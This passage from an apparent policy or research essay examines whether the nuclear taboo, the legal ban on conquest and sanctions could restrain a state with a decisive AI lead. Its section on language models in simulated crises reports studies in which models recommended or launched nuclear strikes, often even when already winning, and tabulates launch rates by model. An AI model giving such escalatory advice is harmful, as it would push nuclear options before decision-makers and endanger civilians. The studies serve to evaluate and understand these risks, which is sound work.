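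AI could also make leaders more careful. Kreps imagines systems that trace the consequences of a blockade or sanctions and reveal risks that a government has missed. A good system might show the leader that nobody can know whether an attack would work. Mueller is less hopeful, because major wars usually result in large part from bad decisions by clever leaders who had reasonably good information. The Iraq estimate supports his view, since the document itself included the dissent.

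Uncertainty about a lead would restrain the leader least when the lead seemed decisive, which is the case that matters most. The leader could still be wrong about its rival's hidden weapons or its own software, but a mistake it had not noticed would not deter it, and both countries would discover the mistake only after an attack had begun.

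## The nuclear taboo as a model for a norm against AI domination

A moral prohibition could restrain even a leading state or firm that was certain of winning, because it does not depend on the risk of failure. A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct, and states that break it can expect condemnation. A taboo is a norm so strong that leaders hardly consider breaking it. The best-known example in international politics is the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since August 1945. If revulsion or fear of disgrace explains part of that record, a similar norm might protect weaker countries from a dominant AI power.

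### Deterrence, tradition and taboo

After 1945, the United States refrained from using nuclear weapons even against enemies that had none. The usual explanation for nuclear restraint is deterrence, meaning that nuclear states feared nuclear retaliation. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) calls this explanation "either wrong or incomplete" and argues that a prohibition on nuclear use developed in that period. Price and Tannenwald make a similar case for chemical weapons in *Norms and Deterrence*.

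On Tannenwald's account, most of the pressure came from outside the American government, which spent part of the 1950s trying to treat nuclear weapons as ordinary ones. Protest movements and non-nuclear states condemned the weapons, as did the Soviet Union, which had an interest in stigmatising them because the United States was ahead. Each crisis that passed without nuclear use then made later use harder to justify. Burr and Kimball (2015), in *Seven decades after Hiroshima, is there still a nuclear taboo?*, trace the change in President Eisenhower's position. In 1955 he said he could use nuclear weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet". During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 he told the British foreign secretary that using them meant crossing "a completely different line".

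Tannenwald thinks the taboo affects leaders in several ways. A president who is tempted to use the bomb must expect condemnation. Officials who regard nuclear use as out of the question may never bring the president a serious plan for it. The taboo also marks who counts as civilised, so a government would have to stop seeing itself as civilised before it could use the bomb. A less welcome effect is that singling out nuclear weapons can make other ways of killing large numbers of people seem acceptable by comparison.

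T. V. Paul defends a weaker view in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009). He argues that leaders have kept up a tradition of non-use because breaking it would damage their country's reputation and set a precedent others might follow. States still plan for nuclear war and threaten it, which they would hardly do if it were unthinkable. A government can abandon a tradition when the stakes are high enough.

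In the payoff condition, Paul's tradition of non-use adds to *C*, what the leader loses even if it succeeds, whereas a full taboo would keep the leader from doing the calculation at all.

### Korea, Vietnam and Iraq

Wars against enemies without nuclear weapons are the best cases for separating these explanations.

| War | Who could have retaliated with nuclear weapons? | Practical objections | Signs of a norm |
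|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | The Soviet Union, with a small arsenal | Few suitable targets | Officials expected revulsion in Asia |
| Vietnam, 1964–72 | The Soviet Union and, from late 1964, China | Little military advantage | The CIA warned against breaking a "20-year taboo" |
| Iraq, 1991 | Nobody with a reason to | Conventional forces were enough | Officials called nuclear weapons "taboo" |

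When China entered the Korean War in November 1950, American officials debated using atomic bombs against it. John Emmerson, a State Department planner, warned that a second atomic attack on an Asian population would cause revulsion across Asia and that the United States would lose its moral position. According to Burr and Kimball, military leaders also failed to find practical targets. Officials discussed the idea quite freely, and *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) notes that the Eisenhower administration later seriously considered ending the war with atomic weapons. Officials were weighing the political damage, which fits Paul's account better than a full taboo.

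By the Vietnam War, American officials were talking about nuclear weapons differently. President Johnson told voters in 1964 that no nation had "loosed the atom against another" for 19 years. A CIA study predicted that if the United States used nuclear weapons, allies would condemn it for dragging the world into a terrible new phase of history. Scientists who advised the Pentagon also doubted the weapons' military value. In 1967 their group, JASON, concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage in Vietnam, and that American forces would be very vulnerable if the other side obtained some.

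Richard Nixon was more willing to consider the bomb. In September 1969 aides to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, drafted a plan that included nuclear strikes on two railway lines and three mountain passes. Nixon decided against escalation the next month, partly because he feared the public reaction. In April 1972 a White House tape recorded him suggesting a nuclear bomb and Kissinger replying that it would be "too much". Nixon raised the idea on other occasions but never pursued it. His repeated suggestions show that he did not treat nuclear use as unthinkable, though Kissinger's reply suggests that Kissinger felt the norm more strongly.

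The 1991 Gulf War is the hardest case of nuclear non-use to explain by deterrence. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union was not going to fight for it. Senior members of the Bush administration called nuclear weapons "unusable" and said that using them would lose the United States the moral high ground. But the United States also did not need them, and the coalition's ground campaign lasted only about 100 hours. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalled in his memoirs that, according to a study of the nuclear options, it would take a considerable number of small weapons to seriously damage a single armoured division in the desert.

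Deterrence therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and Paul's tradition fits all three wars reasonably well. The evidence for a full taboo is best in Iraq, where the temptation was weakest. The historian Francis Gavin (2020) warns in *How Dangerous?* that nobody really knows why there has been no thermonuclear war, despite the confidence of many theorists. The record contains no case in which a forbidden weapon offered an easy and certain victory over an enemy that nobody would avenge, and that is the case that would matter most for AI.

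### Surveys of the public and war games with officials

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed several hundred Americans on how the United States should destroy an al-Qaeda laboratory that was building a nuclear weapon in Syria. When nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to work, about 19% preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success and the conventional one only 45%, about half did. Opponents of nuclear use mostly worried that it would set a precedent other states might later follow against the United States or its allies.

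Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) presented a harsher choice. In its scenario, Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier, and an invasion to end the resulting war would kill 20,000 Americans. About 56% of respondents preferred a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% still did when the toll was two million. About 67% preferred a conventional strike that would kill 100,000. The gap of about 11 points between the nuclear and conventional strikes with the same toll is a rough measure of how much worse people thought it was to kill with a nuclear weapon.

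In 2019 Alida Haworth, Sagan and Valentino asked 3,000 Americans about a preventive attack on North Korea. Most did not want one, but more than a third approved, and many of those would still approve if the strike were nuclear and likely to kill a million North Korean civilians. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) found that many people in Britain, France and Israel would also support nuclear use when it was likely to get better results. But when Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) repeated the Iran experiment, they found that respondents were less willing to bomb civilians if they were first asked about the laws of war.

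These surveys provide little direct evidence about leaders, because the respondents had minutes to think, no advisers and no responsibility for the outcome. Presidents have also departed from public opinion in both directions. In August 1945, 85% of Americans told Gallup they approved of the atomic bombings, but that same month Truman stopped further atomic attacks and told his cabinet that he disliked killing "all those kids". The surveys do show that a president who wanted to use a forbidden weapon could probably find public support for it, at least at first, so public opinion might do little to enforce the norm.

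Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examines the declassified records of 26 war games that American officials and officers played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none, and seem to have been more cautious than the public in later surveys. But the games took place during the Cold War, so a player facing a non-nuclear enemy still had to consider how the Soviet Union might respond. No comparable record exists of officials playing a state that faced no risk of retaliation.

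### Language models in simulated crises

Governments increasingly use AI systems as advisers, so it matters whether those systems have picked up the taboo from their training texts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players simultaneously chose from a menu that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the menu.

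Adding a deadline raised GPT-5.2's use of tactical nuclear weapons from 17% of its games to 100%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one to represent an accident. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, criticizes that rule.

The design may explain much of why the rates were so high. Payne's rules awarded territory to whichever side escalated further, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. The sample was also small.

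Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single multiple-choice questions and got very different results. They put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. Models chose nuclear options, including threats, in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

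One likely reason the two studies' results differ is that the models had different goals. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a crisis between two nuclear states and let the models set their own aims. The models avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models turned to nuclear weapons. But League and Dawson do not claim to know the cause, because they ran each version only a few times and also let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

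The experiment most relevant to a decisive lead rules out retaliation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on the last move of a contest for resources with a rival that had no nuclear weapons. Launching a nuclear strike guaranteed victory. The nuclear power was losing in one version, level with its rival in another, and certain to win without a strike in a third. The table gives the percentage of 30 runs in which each model launched.

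| Model | Losing (English) | Level (English) | Winning (English) | Winning (Japanese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 13 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 | 88 | 79 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
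| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 83 | 100 | 87 |

Four models launched every time in English when they had already won. Others held back, and some held back more in Japanese. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 37% of runs when told to reason in Japanese and 93% when told to reason in English. In the English winning scenario, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it brought up morality unprompted and in 11 of the other 17.

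Touchent presented the task as an academic game, told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and did not mention civilians. A model that launched may simply have been following the rules of the game. Neither this experiment nor Jensen's had a human comparison group. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games teach us about language models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They suspect that models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about backing down.

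The results still matter for advice. In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne told Axios that nobody is handing a chatbot control of missile silos, but that such systems already help shape what human strategists discuss. Tannenwald's taboo works partly by keeping nuclear options from reaching the president. An AI adviser that readily suggests them would bring them back into consideration, and a government that disliked one model's restraint could consult another.

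### What made the nuclear norm possible

The nuclear norm began with an event everyone could see. Photographs and survivors' accounts from Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what the weapon did to people. They did not create a taboo at once, as the Gallup figure shows, but campaigners could point to them for decades. AI-enabled domination might offer no such warning. If a state used a decisive lead successfully, the first case would also be the last, and the victims would be in no position to build a norm afterwards. A failed or partial attempt might serve as a warning, but only if people recognised it, which they would not if the sabotage looked like a series of accidents.

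The line between nuclear and conventional weapons is also unusually clear. Thomas Schelling argued that "no nuclear weapons" is an easier rule to keep than any limit on their size or number, because everyone can tell when somebody has broken it. There is no similarly clear line for AI. A leading state might start by restricting chip exports, then break into a rival's networks, slow down its laboratories and finally disable its air defences. Each step would resemble something states already do, and ordinary software and people would do much of the work.

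The nuclear norm grew stronger slowly, through practice. Eisenhower needed years in office to change his mind, and the CIA could speak of a taboo only after two decades of non-use. An AI advantage might last months, so states would have to establish the norm before anyone could break it. The precedents for such early bans are mixed. In 1899 a conference at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, but in 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and both sides used gas for the rest of the war. In 1995 governments banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, but they were giving up a weapon of modest value.

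Finally, the nuclear norm had a mass movement behind it. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982 against the nuclear arms race. Many feared for their own lives, since a nuclear war would have killed people in every country that fought it. Citizens of a state with a decisive AI lead would have less personal reason to protest, because the victims of domination would be foreigners. They might march over lost jobs or the danger that AI escapes human control, and such protests could slow the leader down without opposing domination. The countries at risk would have the strongest motive to campaign. Non-nuclear states did so with some success after 1945, but the nuclear powers then needed their votes and friendship.

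### Where a norm could draw the line

The most promising rule is a ban on attacking another state's nuclear forces, or the systems that command them, by any means. Because the ban names a target instead of a technology, it would cover both missile strikes and cyberattacks. It would also protect the deterrent that keeps weaker nuclear states safe. Even a strong state has a selfish reason to accept it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* warns that attacks on a rival's military networks could blind the rival and set off "dead hand", an automated Soviet system for launching nuclear weapons.

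Governments do not currently treat such attacks as unthinkable. Burr and Kimball quote the vice chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff complaining that Russia's planned mobile missiles "would be hard for us to hit in a first strike". Some attacks would also be hard to classify under the rule, because some satellites and communications links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An intruder that is only spying on a command network looks much like one preparing to disable it. The rule also would not protect the great majority of countries, which have no nuclear weapons.

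A ban on attacking civilian infrastructure would protect everyone, but states have already broken a version of it. In July 2015, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States and Russia, agreed at the United Nations that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. That December, hackers whom Western governments link to Russia cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Russia denied responsibility, which a state can hardly do after a nuclear explosion.

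A third candidate is the norm that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear states have said this in some form. The norm could reduce the risk of accidental war, but a leader could still choose domination without handing any decision to a machine.

### A leader that nobody could punish

If a state gained a decisive lead, some of the reasons for respecting the nuclear norm would no longer apply. Opponents of nuclear use in the 2013 survey cared most about precedent, but a precedent is frightening only if somebody else may one day be able to follow it. Reputation, which Paul emphasises, would matter less to a state that no longer needed willing allies. Much of what looks like a moral rule may be prudence that leaders no longer recognise as prudence, and they might recognise it again once the danger had gone.

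The revulsion and self-image that Tannenwald describes could survive a decisive lead. The best evidence that they have an effect apart from the fear of retaliation comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when officials who had little reason to fear it still spoke of a taboo. Players in the war games Pauly studied were similarly reluctant to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear opponents. Leaders who had grown up with a norm against AI domination might keep to it from habit for some time after they gained such a lead.

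But revulsion at nuclear weapons would not necessarily extend to AI. The survey respondents who accepted conventional bombing more readily than a nuclear strike with the same death toll were reacting partly to the weapon. If a leading state disabled a rival's missiles and replaced its government with few deaths, its officials could tell themselves and their citizens that they had spared the world a nuclear war. The nuclear taboo could deter a state from burning cities to win, but a norm against bloodless domination would have to rest on disgust at something else.

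## The legal prohibition of conquest

International law already prohibits states from taking another state's territory by force, even when nobody dies. This rule against the most familiar kind of domination is less than a century old, and no court can make a great power obey it. Its value as a check on whoever leads in AI therefore depends on how much it has changed the behaviour of strong states.

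### The rule and its sources

Before 1928 a state could lawfully go to war over a wrong it claimed to have suffered, and keep the land it won. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of that year, which 63 states eventually joined, renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, law professors at Yale, explain in *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, in Gulf News, that an aggressor could still capture a city after the pact but no longer gained legal title to it.

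The pact left a gap because it dealt only with "war". When Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, it called the fighting an incident. The United Nations Charter of 1945 closed the gap by prohibiting force. Article 2(4) requires states to refrain from the threat or use of force against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence". The two main exceptions are force that the Security Council authorises and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs".

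Preventive war fits neither exception, since no attack has occurred. Many lawyers accept a narrow right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but few extend it to a danger that may arise years later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the strike. In June 2025 the United States told the Council that its own strikes on Iran's nuclear sites were collective self-defence. The law had not changed, but the Council adopted no condemnation, which the United States could have vetoed.

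States also have a duty not to recognise conquests. In 1932 the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not recognise Japan's gains in Manchuria, and the UN General Assembly stated the principle for all states in 1970. A treaty that a state signs under threat of force is void, so a leading state could not make a conquest legal by forcing the loser to cede the territory in a treaty.

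Virtually every government accepts the rule against conquest, at least implicitly, and Aeon's *How it became wrong for nations to conquer others* notes that hardly anyone openly defends annexing conquered land. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, finds that limits on conquest already existed in nineteenth-century imperialism. But the rule is easiest to accept for a country that already has the land it wants. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that President Woodrow Wilson found it easier to defend other countries' borders because the United States had finished expanding across the continent. A state that leads in AI might support the rule while it was content with its borders, but that would reveal little about how it would behave if it wanted more land.

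### Enforcement without a court

The International Court of Justice hears only cases to which states have consented, and it has no police to enforce its rulings. In 1986 it ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, including by laying mines in its ports. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In March 2022 the court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, but Russia continued the invasion.

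Enforcement is therefore up to other states. They can refuse to recognise a conquest, which makes it less useful to the conqueror. Foreign banks will not lend against land whose title their courts reject, and foreign airlines and shipping companies stay away. Other states can also impose sanctions, expel the aggressor from organisations it values, arm the victim, or fight on its side.

Refusing to recognise a conquest can take decades to have any effect. *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* lists Estonia, which the Soviet Union annexed in 1940, among the buffer states that died by conquest. The United States never recognised the annexation of Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania and went on dealing with their diplomats in exile. For half a century, this did not loosen Soviet control. But when the Soviet Union weakened, the three countries could present themselves as restoring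 their independence rather than breaking up a state.

The international response was much faster when Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990. The Security Council condemned the invasion within a day and passed eleven more resolutions. A coalition of 35 countries then drove out the Iraqi army in six weeks. A 2022 Economist article on the decline of conquest calls this war the clearest recent example of states enforcing the norm. But Iraq was a middling power facing the strongest military in the world. When the United States itself invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Council's authorisation, no coalition formed to stop it and no major economy imposed sanctions.

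### Whether the rule reduced conquest

Several scholars have found a large decline in conquest. Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, concluded that attempts to change borders by coercion had become much less common over the previous half-century. Fazal counts "state deaths", in which a country loses its formal independence. In a passage from her book quoted in The Weaker Party's *what's the difference?* (2022), she writes that states now disappear far more often by agreement, as East Germany and Czechoslovakia did, than by violence. North Vietnam's conquest of the South in 1975 is one of the few probable exceptions.

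Hathaway and Shapiro examined all known cases since 1816 in which a state acquired territory during a military conflict. The table shows their averages beside The Economist's calculations. Both draw on the Correlates of War project, and The Economist also uses attempted conquests recorded by the political scientist Dan Altman.

| Measure | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Conquests a year (Hathaway and Shapiro) | About 1.2 (1816–1928) | 0.26 (since the Second World War) |
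| A state's chance of suffering a conquest in a given year (Hathaway and Shapiro) | 1.33% | 0.17% |
| Land conquered a year, in square miles (Hathaway and Shapiro) | 114,088 | 5,772 |
| Share of the world's people who came under new rulers by conquest (The Economist) | Perhaps 1% in a typical decade (1850–1940) | About 0.001% in the 40 years to 2022, leaving out Ukraine |
| Violent bids for territory, leaving out small islands and unpopulated areas (The Economist) | About one a year (from the First World War) | Almost none |

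Conquests became smaller as well as rarer, averaging about 95,000 square miles before 1928 and about 22,000 since 1945. Each state's risk of conquest fell partly because that risk is now spread across many more states.

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, agrees that attempts to conquer whole countries became rare, but finds that attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, a state typically started a war and then occupied a large territory. Since then, it has more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war, a tactic called a *fait accompli*. The attacker picks somewhere with few inhabitants and no garrison, expecting that the owner will not fight to get it back. Argentina wrongly expected this in 1982, and Britain sent a fleet and retook the Falkland Islands.

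Altman's new book, *Taking Territory*, extends his data to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), he finds that miscalculated seizures set off many of the wars since 1945, and that the motives often involved image, domestic politics or the ambitions of military officers.

The totals depend on what the researcher counts. Altman's earlier dataset contained 112 land grabs, but The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* points out that 28 of them were the victim's immediate attempts to retake the land, which leaves 84 distinct cases. The dataset also left out conquests by brute force, such as Iraq's seizure of Kuwait. Hathaway and Shapiro counted land that changed hands, whereas Altman counts attempts, including tiny and failed ones, so both accounts may be right about how conquest has changed.

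The two accounts cannot both be right about the cause. All forcible conquest is illegal, large or small, so if the law had been the main restraint, small seizures should have declined along with large ones. In Altman's data, seizures that carry little risk of war did not decline, and he concludes that states are avoiding war more than they are respecting borders. A defender of the law could answer that other states enforce it mainly against large breaches, as they did over Kuwait, so small ones remain tempting. That answer is reasonable, but it means the rule depends on how other states react, and a state with a decisive lead would have less reason to fear their reaction.

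The timing of the decline also fits poorly with Hathaway and Shapiro's argument. *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest* notes that in their own data the area conquered per decade began to fall after the 1890s, more than a generation before the pact. Averaging over 1816 to 1928 hides this. Conquest continued between 1929 and 1948, but the victims later recovered almost all the land, which Hathaway and Shapiro treat as evidence that the law had changed. However, most of it was returned only because Germany and Japan were defeated, and the Soviet Union, one of the victors, kept much of what it had taken. A contributor to ISSF's *Roundtable XXI 15*, a scholarly discussion of their book, finds "a heroic narrative of the rise of international law" underneath the argument.

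In *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, Paul Hensel, Michael Allison and Ahmed Khanani compared treaties over two centuries to see how different promises affected conflict. They found less conflict where states gave general guarantees of each other's territory, but more where treaties prohibited only taking territory by force. The treaties may not have caused the extra conflict, since states that expect trouble have more reason to sign them. Most of the benefit came from the pressure of other states that had accepted the norm of territorial integrity, not from the treaties themselves.

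The Economist gives several other reasons for the decline. Trade lets a country buy what it once had to seize, modern economies depend on skilled workers who leave or resist when an invader arrives, and nationalism makes occupation expensive. AI might weaken some of these reasons. If machines did most of the work, a conqueror would no longer need the local population to cooperate, and land with minerals or cheap energy would make up more of a country's value.

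### From Crimea to Greenland

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. The UN General Assembly declared the referendum there invalid by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions, and most governments still treat the peninsula as Ukrainian. In September 2022, seven months into its full invasion, Russia announced the annexation of four more Ukrainian regions, none of which it wholly controlled. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against the annexations, but the General Assembly condemned them by 143 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions.

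The Economist estimated that Russia then occupied about 15% of Ukraine, or roughly 35,000 square miles. At Hathaway and Shapiro's average rates of conquest, seizing that much land would have taken all the world's states combined six years in the period since 1945, but less than four months before 1928.

Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut major Russian banks off from the main international payment messaging system and restricted sales of advanced technology. The Council of Europe expelled Russia. But Russia's economy shrank by only 1% or 2% in 2022 and grew by more than 3% the following year, helped by war spending and by oil sales to China and India. Western arms probably harmed Russia more than the sanctions did.

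Support for Ukraine at the UN later weakened. In February 2025 the General Assembly voted 93 to 18, with 65 abstentions, for a resolution that called for a just peace and reaffirmed Ukraine's borders. The United States and Russia both voted against it. That April, Reuters published the text of an American peace proposal under which the United States would legally recognize Russian control over Crimea.

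The United States, which had done the most to promote the rule, was by then testing it. CSIS refers to the "overseas raids and threats of land grabs" of President Trump's first year back in office. In January 2025 he declined to rule out using military force to take control of Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, or the Panama Canal. On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked targets in Venezuela, seized its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The administration described this as law enforcement. Later that month Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed an American takeover of Greenland, then said in Davos that he would not use force and withdrew the tariff threat. The second campaign against Iran began five weeks later.

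Some observers think the norm against conquest is now failing. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls it a crumbling pillar and warns that other powers may be tempted to seize territory if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, particularly if other states recognise the transfer. In 2022, Fazal worried that the war might lead more states to absorb others by force. Before the full invasion, Hathaway and Shapiro had called Crimea the exception that proves the rule, because such conquests were rare and nearly every state had rejected this one. The Economist still thought in 2022 that Western countries were determined to uphold the norm.

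The record since then supports the pessimists about great powers. Russia kept fighting for land despite near-universal condemnation. The American president backed down over Greenland after allies and investors reacted badly, so it is hard to credit the law for his retreat. The optimists have a better case on recognition, since only a handful of governments have recognized Russia's annexations. American recognition of them would damage the rule much more than another small seizure would, because a conqueror can only get recognition from other states.

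Counts of conquests leave out the operation in Venezuela because it took no territory, although Article 2(4) also protects political independence. Fazal observes in *The Return of Conquest?* that the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq qualify as violent state deaths, even though the United States did not want either country's land and left their borders largely unchanged. An AI leader could overthrow several governments without changing any of the figures in the table above.

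### Three uses of an AI lead

Suppose a leading state uses AI-directed drones to seize a rival's province in an afternoon, without killing anyone. Legally, this is the easiest case. The operation is a use of force, the annexation is void, and other states must not recognise it. The speed and lack of casualties make no legal difference, though they may matter a great deal in practice. Altman finds that states still attempt quick seizures of lightly defended land, and better surveillance and planning could help the leading state choose territory that its owner would not fight to keep.

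Disabling a rival's nuclear arsenal through its computer networks is harder to classify. The Charter predates cyberattacks, and no treaty defines when one counts as force. The most widely cited guide is the *Tallinn Manual*, which a group of legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre. It compares the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of a physical attack. By that test, code that wrecked missiles or their launchers would be a use of force, but it is open to dispute whether the same is true of code that only blocked launch orders for a day and damaged nothing. The Pentagon's law of war manual suggests that crippling a military's logistics by cyber means might be a use of force, and it would be odd to treat an attack on its nuclear command more leniently.

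The leader would probably claim self-defence, but that argument fails unless the rival has attacked or is about to. If the leader's operation counts as an armed attack, the rival may lawfully use force in reply, though by then it would have lost its most powerful weapons.

Operations below the threshold of force may still break the weaker rule of non-intervention. In the Nicaragua case the court explained that a state may not coerce another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. The victim of a breach may demand that the interference stop, ask for compensation and take proportionate peaceful countermeasures, but it may not respond with force.

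The rule is least useful against a leader that gains control of a rival's politics through persuasion and economic dependence. An act breaks the rule only if it is coercive, and persuading voters is not normally coercion, even if an AI system does it far better than any human campaigner. Changing the vote count or disabling the election computers would be illegal. The law is less clear on secretly flooding a country with false stories, because lawyers disagree about whether deception on that scale deprives a people of its choice.

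Economic pressure is mostly lawful as well. At the conference that drafted the Charter, Brazil proposed extending Article 2(4) to economic measures, and the other states declined. In the Nicaragua case, the court found that the American trade embargo and aid cuts did not breach the rule of non-intervention, though the embargo did breach a commercial treaty between the two countries. A leader that supplied AI to a country's hospitals, banks and ministries could threaten to switch it off unless the country changed its alliances. Using its lead this way might breach only a contract or a trade agreement.

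| Use of the lead | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Seizing a province, or threatening to attack unless the owner cedes it | Illegal use or threat of force |
| Destroying missiles through a cyberattack | Illegal use of force |
| Blocking launch orders for a short time without damage | Disputed as force; probably illegal intervention |
| Changing another country's vote count | Illegal intervention |
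| Secret mass disinformation | Disputed |
| Open persuasion by AI systems | Generally lawful |
| Making AI services conditional on a change of policy | Usually lawful, unless a treaty or contract prohibits it |

A leading state could therefore gain a great deal of control over other countries without breaking the law. If its lawyers ruled out the operations at the top of the table, it might turn to those at the bottom, which are slower but give the victim no legal complaint and other states no agreed reason to impose sanctions.

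### Sanctions on a leader that no longer needs trade

For now, a country leading in AI would be vulnerable to sanctions. CSIS notes that the expertise behind advanced chips is spread across firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, and that the United States could not easily build it up at home. China controls 98% of the world's gallium and processes 90% of its rare earths, and has already used export controls on critical minerals in a trade dispute with the United States. If these suppliers acted together, they could stop the leader from building more AI computers, though the machines it already had would keep running.

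Sanctions raise *C* in the payoff condition. With the earlier figures, they would deter a leader certain of success only if they caused it losses equal to at least half the value of the prize. The sanctions on Russia, among the most extensive ever imposed on a large economy, did not come close to stopping the war. The governments imposing them also limited the damage to themselves, for example by continuing to buy Russian gas. Sanctioning an AI leader would hurt them more if their own economies ran on its AI, because the leader could retaliate by cutting off their access.

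Self-sufficiency would weaken sanctions further. A leader whose machines could mine, refine and manufacture everything it needed would lose little if others refused to trade with it. It would also gain less from peaceful trade, which would lower *V*, the value of not pressing. But mines and chip factories take years to build, even with excellent designs, so a state could have a decisive military lead well before it had a self-sufficient economy. Sanctions might still hurt it during that interval, unless it could force its suppliers to deliver.

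The suppliers would have the most influence before the lead became decisive, while the leader still needed their chips and minerals to extend it. But to use that influence at that stage, they would have to give up large sales to punish a country that had not yet conquered anyone or broken any law.

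## Limited aims, moral objections and risk aversion

Even a leader that feared neither sanctions nor retaliation could hold back because it did not want what it could take or thought taking it would be wrong.

### Bostrom's list

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom gives five reasons why a human organisation might not use a decisive advantage. Its goals may be easy to satisfy, or it may not make decisions by trying to maximise anything. It may be unsure what a takeover would lead to. Its members may distrust one another, and the drawbacks of a takeover may be too great.

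The point about goals depends on how much an actor values additional resources. Some actors value every extra unit as much as the last, without limit, so twice the territory is twice as good. Bostrom thinks people and governments are rarely like this. *Quote of the week* (2014) reproduces a passage in which he observes that a person will not usually bet everything she owns on an even chance of doubling it, and that a state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. Both bets only break even on average, so even a slightly cautious actor would refuse them, and such refusals are little evidence of how a state would respond to good odds.

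Bostrom uses "rules that do not maximise" to mean ways of choosing other than picking the option with the highest expected value. A decision-maker may give extra weight to the worst outcome. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes this from ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets whose probabilities are unknown. An untried attack on a nuclear power would be such a bet. A "satisficer" looks for an outcome that is good enough and stops there. Someone with a "deontological" constraint refuses certain acts however good the results would be. Bostrom adds that people often act out an identity or a social role, so a president who sees herself as the defender of a republic may never consider what conquest would gain.

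### Gambling with 30% of the world

Suppose a state holds 30% of the world's resources and can gamble them on an attack that will leave it with everything or nothing. If holding everything is worth 1, holding nothing is worth 0, and other costs are ignored, the payoff condition reduces to *p* > *V*, where *p* is the probability that the attack succeeds and *V* is the value of the 30% the state already has.

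If value rises in proportion to resources, *V* is 0.30, and the state attacks whenever its chance of success is above 0.30. If value rises as the square root of resources, *V* is √0.30, or about 0.55. If it rises as the fourth root, so that the first few per cent of resources matter far more than the rest, *V* is about 0.74.

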